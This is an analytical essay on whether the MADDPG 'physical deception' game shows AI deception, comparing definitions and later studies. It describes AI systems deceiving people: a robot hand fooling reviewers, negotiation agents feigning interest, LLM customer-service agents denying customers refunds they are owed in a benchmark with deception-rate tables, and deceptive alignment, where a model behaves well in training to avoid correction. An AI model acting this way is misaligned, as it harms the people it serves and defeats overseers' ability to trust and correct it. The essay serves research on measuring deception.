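Lowe and colleagues wrote that their agents "deceive" the adversary. OpenAI's announcement of the same work doesn't use that word, and describes the agents only as hiding the location they intend to reach. The difference matters because an adversary that can't tell which landmark is the target is uncertain rather than mistaken, and definitions of deception differ on whether keeping someone uncertain is enough.

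### Hiding the truth

The definition that fits the game best comes from the military strategists Bell and Whaley, who called deception "the distortion of perceived reality". They divided it into simulation, or "showing the false", and dissimulation, or "hiding the true". Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) applied the distinction to reinforcement learning in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*. In their example, a driver in Paris with three possible destinations dissimulates by taking a route that makes some progress towards all of them. A driver who set off towards the wrong destination to draw an observer there would be simulating.

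Splitting up is also dissimulation, because one agent's position points to the target and the other's to the decoy, so together they favour neither. Bell and Whaley's broader definition fits less well. The adversary starts each episode with no information about the target, and a team that hides the target perfectly gives it none, so it is hard to say what the team has distorted. The best reply is that the team causes the adversary's continuing ignorance, since a team that ignored the adversary would soon have revealed the target.

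Liu and colleagues' own agents aim for this kind of ignorance directly. One of their two methods estimates how likely each goal would look to an observer, and then picks, from the actions that make progress towards the real goal, the one that leaves the observer most uncertain. The method measures uncertainty as entropy, which for two landmarks is

−p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the observer gives to one of them. Entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and zero when the observer is certain. A MADDPG team that fully conceals the target keeps the adversary at 1 bit, although none of its networks calculates this number.

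The team also has an advantage over the driver, who must eventually reach a destination. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work that found every path has a "last deceptive point", after which the real goal looks more likely than any other. Two agents can instead stand on two landmarks until the episode ends, so their final positions need not reveal more than their first ones.

Liu and colleagues also asked 69 people, who had been warned about possible deception, to estimate the likelihood of each destination as an agent moved. The participants identified a deceptive agent's true goal less reliably than an honest agent's, though the goal became clearer as the agent took more actions. Lowe and colleagues had no comparable estimates from their adversary, because its network outputs only movements.

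### Causing false beliefs

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of systems that have learned to deceive, uses a narrower definition. A system deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than telling the truth. It need not intend this or even be aware of the other party. In one of the survey's examples, human reviewers rewarded a simulated robot hand for seeming to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which made the reviewers believe it had succeeded.

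The team in physical deception could meet this definition without understanding anything about the adversary, but evidence that the adversary holds a false belief is missing. The adversary doesn't output its beliefs, though under the original squared penalty its position roughly indicates them. By the earlier formula, an adversary three-quarters of the way from the target to the decoy is acting as if the decoy had a 75% chance of being the target. A misled adversary would tend to end up closer to the decoy than to the target, while an uninformed one would stay midway between them.

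This reading works only if the adversary has learned to play well. But the adversaries in Google's replication scored about as well as one that always waits at the midpoint, so their scores are not evidence that they held false beliefs. A team also cannot systematically mislead an adversary whose probabilities are accurate on average.

Bluffing in poker is an argument for a looser reading. Park and colleagues count a bluff by Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, as deception. Pluribus made a large bet without the best cards and scared the other players into folding. Good players know that large bets are sometimes bluffs, so a bluff may leave them unsure rather than convinced. If a bluff is still deception, sending an agent to the decoy might be too, because it looks like the move of an agent heading for the target. But a bluffer shows its opponents only the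 misleading bet, while the adversary in physical deception sees one agent on the decoy and its partner on the target at the same time. The comparison therefore works better for the decoy agent alone than for the team.

A more permissive definition appears in Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), a later survey that is also called *AI Deception*. They treat deception as a signal from one party to another and set three conditions:

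1. The receiver's action benefits the sender, or could do so.
2. The action is a rational response to what the receiver believes.
3. The receiver's belief does not match the sender's.

The third condition does not require the belief to be false. An uninformed adversary that waits at the midpoint therefore satisfies all three: the team gains from its distance from the target, the midpoint is the rational place for it to wait, and its belief that either landmark is equally likely to be the target doesn't match what the team knows. But the conditions would also cover many people who profit from keeping a secret. Elsewhere in the survey, Chen and colleagues describe deception as causing false beliefs, which would exclude cases where the adversary is only unsure.

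They also suggest ways to tell a deceptive strategy from an accidental error. A deceptive signal should become more likely when it is more useful to the sender, recur in similar situations, and change the receiver's behaviour in a controlled test. Such a test could replace the trained decoy agent with one that stays away from the decoy, and compare the adversary's movements. Neither Lowe and colleagues nor Google reported one. In Google's replication, the adversary's success rate was about the same whichever method was used to train the team, which is some evidence against a large effect.

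### Intent and omission

Many philosophers hold that deceiving someone requires intending to make them believe something false. By this standard the game does not involve deception, because the policies have no component that represents the adversary's beliefs, and a team that only hides the target is not trying to create a false belief.

Some theories of mind have weaker requirements for intention. Park and colleagues discuss the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it helps explain what it does. Even this view gives little reason to say that the agents intend to deceive, since a rule such as "the first agent takes landmark A and the second takes landmark B" would produce the same final positions. The decision trees in *MAVIPER* came close to such a rule. Saying that the agents want to confuse the adversary adds nothing to the prediction. Saying so would improve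 the prediction if, for example, the agents covered the decoy only when the adversary could see them.

In IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception*, the researcher Heather Roff argues that AI agents can deceive without a theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others want and believe, although she thinks intent requires one. She says agents can learn deceptive behaviour "as simple as hiding resources or information" without understanding what deception is. She distinguishes acts of commission, such as sending false information, from acts of omission, such as withholding information.

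Physical deception fits her account, although it blurs the line between the two kinds of act. The decoy agent moves to a landmark that isn't the target. But if the pair divide the landmarks by a rule that ignores which one is the target, their movements contain no false information and have the same effect as an omission.

### Whether the behaviour emerged

There are good reasons to call the agents' splitting up emergent. They learned it by trial and error rather than being programmed to do it, and the reward formula gives them nothing for standing on the decoy. The rewards did not make this behaviour inevitable either, since DDPG agents with the same rewards did not learn to split up reliably.

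On the other hand, the formula rewards the team for the adversary's distance from the target, which the team can influence only through what the adversary sees. The designers also named the task "physical deception", which suggests that they expected this behaviour. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists deception among the problems that private information can cause. In this task, the designers gave private information to one side and rewarded that side when the other failed. Park and colleagues say of competitive games in general that it is "not so surprising" that systems become deceptive in environments that select for deception.

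If the formula left out the adversary's distance, the team's reward would be −d_team, the negative of its nearest agent's distance from the target, and the second agent would have no reason to cover the decoy. The agents discovered the behaviour themselves in response to an incentive that the designers had built into the reward.

Other designers have rewarded deception more directly. Chen and colleagues call this approach deceptive reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues write a typical objective as

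(1 − ω)·r + ω·d

where r is the ordinary reward, d is a measure of how well the agent deceives an observer, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2021), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, gave agents an extra reward for shifting an estimate of what another player believed about their role. The team's reward in physical deception has no such term. It depends on where the adversary goes, whatever the adversary believes.

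Chen and colleagues contrast deceptive reinforcement learning with deceptive alignment, in which a system deceives without being explicitly rewarded for it. The system has acquired a goal that its developers did not intend and understands that they would correct it if they found out, so it behaves well during training and testing in order to be deployed. The physical deception agents are a poor example of deceptive alignment. They pursue the reward that their designers chose, they hide information from another trained agent rather than from the designers, and their observations contain no information about training. The game is much closer to deceptive reinforcement learning, even though its reward has no term for belief.

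An older experiment with robots is a closer parallel. In *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests* (2009), Mitri, Floreano and Keller evolved robots that competed for food and could emit blue light. At first the robots emitted light at random, but because they gathered around the food, their light helped others find it. Over generations, the robots evolved to give away less information, but they never stopped completely. As the light became less informative, suppressing it brought less benefit. The physical deception team similarly has little incentive to remove the last small clues to its target.

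Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) published *Deal or No Deal?* in the same month as the MADDPG paper. Their agents negotiated over how to divide a set of items, and some learned to feign interest in items that were worth nothing to them so they could later concede them as an apparent compromise. *Deal or No Deal?* states that the agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". This is a clearer case of showing the false than the MADDPG result, since the agents misrepresent in words what they value. However, the agents had first learned from human negotiations and may have picked up the tactic there, so it is less clear that the deception emerged from reward alone.

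### How others cite the result

Researchers who use the game as a benchmark usually cite it for the task or for MADDPG. Writers on deception have had more reason to discuss the behaviour itself. However, *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), a review of deception among agents that learn together, cites Lowe and colleagues only for MADDPG, as an example of a successful algorithm. It cites a 2020 paper by Ghiya and Sycara as evidence that a group of agents can "learn how to deceive an adversary", though the physical deception game, published three years earlier, would also have been an example.

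*A Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Environment for Detecting and Penalizing Betrayal* (Pittaras, 2022) cites Chelărescu's review but not Lowe and colleagues. Roff's article does not cite them either, though their game matches her description of agents that learn to hide information.

The two large surveys of AI deception also omit the game. The 2023 version of Park and colleagues' survey has sections on *Diplomacy*, *StarCraft II*, poker and negotiation, and its examples from 2017 are Lewis and colleagues' negotiators and the robot hand. The other survey, by Chen and colleagues, discusses simulation and dissimulation in reinforcement learning and cites work by Aitchison and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, among others, but not the MADDPG paper.

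So none of these five works presents physical deception as an early example of AI deception. Five is too few to show how rarely other works do so, but readers might expect the two surveys to include a well-known early example. Two likely reasons for its absence are that the game takes up little space in a paper about a training method, and that Park and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems that deceive people.

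### How later studies test for deception

Pittaras's experiment shows that deception is much easier to measure when agents send messages. Each agent sees the other's grid but not its own, and tells the other where to look for food. An agent can gain from sending its partner to an empty square, because the uneaten food may later move to its own grid. Pittaras trained one agent against a partner that was always honest, and counted a betrayal whenever the trained agent's intended message pointed to a square without food. Betrayals became more common during training, and the agent earned more than an honest one.

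This measure can count errors as betrayals, because an untrained agent that sends random messages will often point to an empty square. The rise in the count during training suggests that the later betrayals were more than errors, but it doesn't show what the agent knew when it sent any particular message.

Language models raise the same problem, because a false statement may be a lie or a mistake. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduced KnownLieBench, which tests whether a model can answer a question correctly before giving it an incentive to lie. The model plays a customer-service agent. In one case, a customer is entitled to a refund to their card, but the company would rather keep the money. The researchers first ask the model what the customer is owed, with no customer present and no business incentive. They score the later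 conversation for deception only if the model answers correctly.

The test has 112 cases in eight areas of customer service. In 64 of them the customer is owed something, and in 48 the company is right to refuse. The researchers ran every case under three sets of instructions: one gave the model an incentive to deny the claim without telling it to lie, one told it to lie, and one was an honest control. They repeated each of these at three levels of the simulated customer's initial trust in the agent, which made 1,008 conversations per model and 18,144 across 18 models.

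These are the deception rates for five of the models when the customer began with low trust:

| Model | Incentive only | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 35.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.1% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0% | 98.4% |

The researchers call lies in the first column "emergent" because the model has an incentive to lie but is not told to. By that standard, the agents' splitting up in the physical deception task is emergent too. The distinction is useful because, in the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied about equally often when told to, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied far more often when it had only an incentive.

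KnownLieBench also records whether each lie worked. Among the 11 models that lied often enough to compare, raising the customer's initial trust from low to high increased the success rate of lies told under incentive alone from about 18% to 58%. The models lied at about the same rate at every level of trust, so counting lies alone would not have shown this change. Similarly, counting how often the team covers both landmarks would not show whether the adversary lost track of the target.

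In physical deception, it is easier to establish that the team knows where the target is, because the target's position is among its inputs. The rest of the test is harder to apply. An agent's position is not a claim that could be true or false, and Lowe and colleagues had no control team without an incentive to hide the target. Such a team could have the same observations but be rewarded only for being close to the target (−d_team). If the adversary found the target much more often against the control team than against the original one, that would show that the incentive led the original team to reveal less.

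Neither experiment measures beliefs directly. In a separate study of two language models, the KnownLieBench researchers looked inside the networks for signs that the models still recognised what the customer was owed while denying it. The signal was weaker when the models were instructed to deceive, but the researchers warn against treating it as a measure of belief or intent. The customer in the main experiment is a program whose trust rises and falls by a fixed formula, so the success rates may not apply to people.
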